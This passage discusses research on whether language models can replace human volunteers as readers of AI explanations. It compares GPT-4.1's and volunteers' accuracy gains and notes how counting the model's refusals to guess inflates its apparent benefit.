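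Hong and Roth tested human volunteers and two language models, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1, as readers of the explanations. Unlike the volunteers, the models could decline to guess, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The table compares the volunteers with GPT-4.1 reading GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. GPT-4.1's gains are in percentage points, and its figure in the last row is a simple average.

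| How the new question was made | Volunteers' accuracy | GPT-4.1's gain, refusals counted as wrong | GPT-4.1's gain when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% → 54% | 20.5 | 4.2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% → 47% | 14.9 | 2.1 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% → 58% | 18.0 | 2.2 |
| Assumption reversed with an "if" clause | 36% → 40% | 18.6 | −1.7 |
| Supporting facts added | 76% → 82% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
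| Key term replaced with a similar one | 76% → 80% | 15.1 | 4.0 |
| Quantifier changed | 82% → 84% | 23.4 | 1.4 |
| Overall | 61.4% → 63.4% | 15.9 | 1.8 |

Much of GPT-4.1's apparent gain, which is eight times the volunteers', comes from answering more often. It declined to answer 36% of the questions when it had no explanation and 19% when it had one. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only 1.8 points. That figure probably understates the benefit, because the extra questions it attempted may have been harder. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy on all the questions would have risen from about 72% to 79%, still more than the volunteers gained.

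The volunteers and GPT-4.1 also benefited from explanations on different kinds of question. The volunteers gained most when the new question included supporting facts, but GPT-4.1 gained least on those questions if refusals are counted as wrong. A researcher who chose test questions by GPT-4.1's gains would have dropped the kind where explanations helped people most. On questions with a reversed assumption, the volunteers did worse than chance, while GPT-4.1, when given no explanation, was right on 83% of those it answered. Hong and Roth don't explain this gap.

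The models' individual predictions didn't match the volunteers' well either. GPT-3.5 agreed with the volunteers on 60% of the questions without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1 agreed on about 57% in both cases. The volunteers were right 61% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 84% of the time when it answered, so they would agree on about 58% of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. The agreement is therefore no evidence that GPT-4.1 tends to get the same questions wrong as people do.

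A model reader may also solve the task itself instead of predicting the target. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that many of the model readers' predictions stayed the same whether their prompts contained examples, explanations or neither. In its test on film reviews, the target had misclassified half of the reviews. Every reader matched the target's answers only 45–53% of the time, about what a reader would score by giving each review's correct sentiment. The paper cautions that unchanged predictions alone don't prove that readers ignored the explanations.

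Psychologists have a similar dispute about replacing human participants with language models. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) acknowledges studies in which models' answers matched people's, but argues that models can't simulate people in situations too far from their training data. It also finds that different models can give substantially different responses. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes several ways of validating simulated participants, including tests of whether people can tell the model's responses from human ones. A model could pass such a test and still learn from an explanation that confuses people, or fail to learn from one that helps them.

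Using models instead of people as readers makes large experiments possible. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, self-explanations improved prediction accuracy by at most about one percentage point more than other models' explanations did. At their readers' accuracy of about 81%, detecting a one-point difference between separate groups of people would take roughly 24,000 predictions per group, whereas Hong and Roth's volunteers made 700 predictions with explanations.
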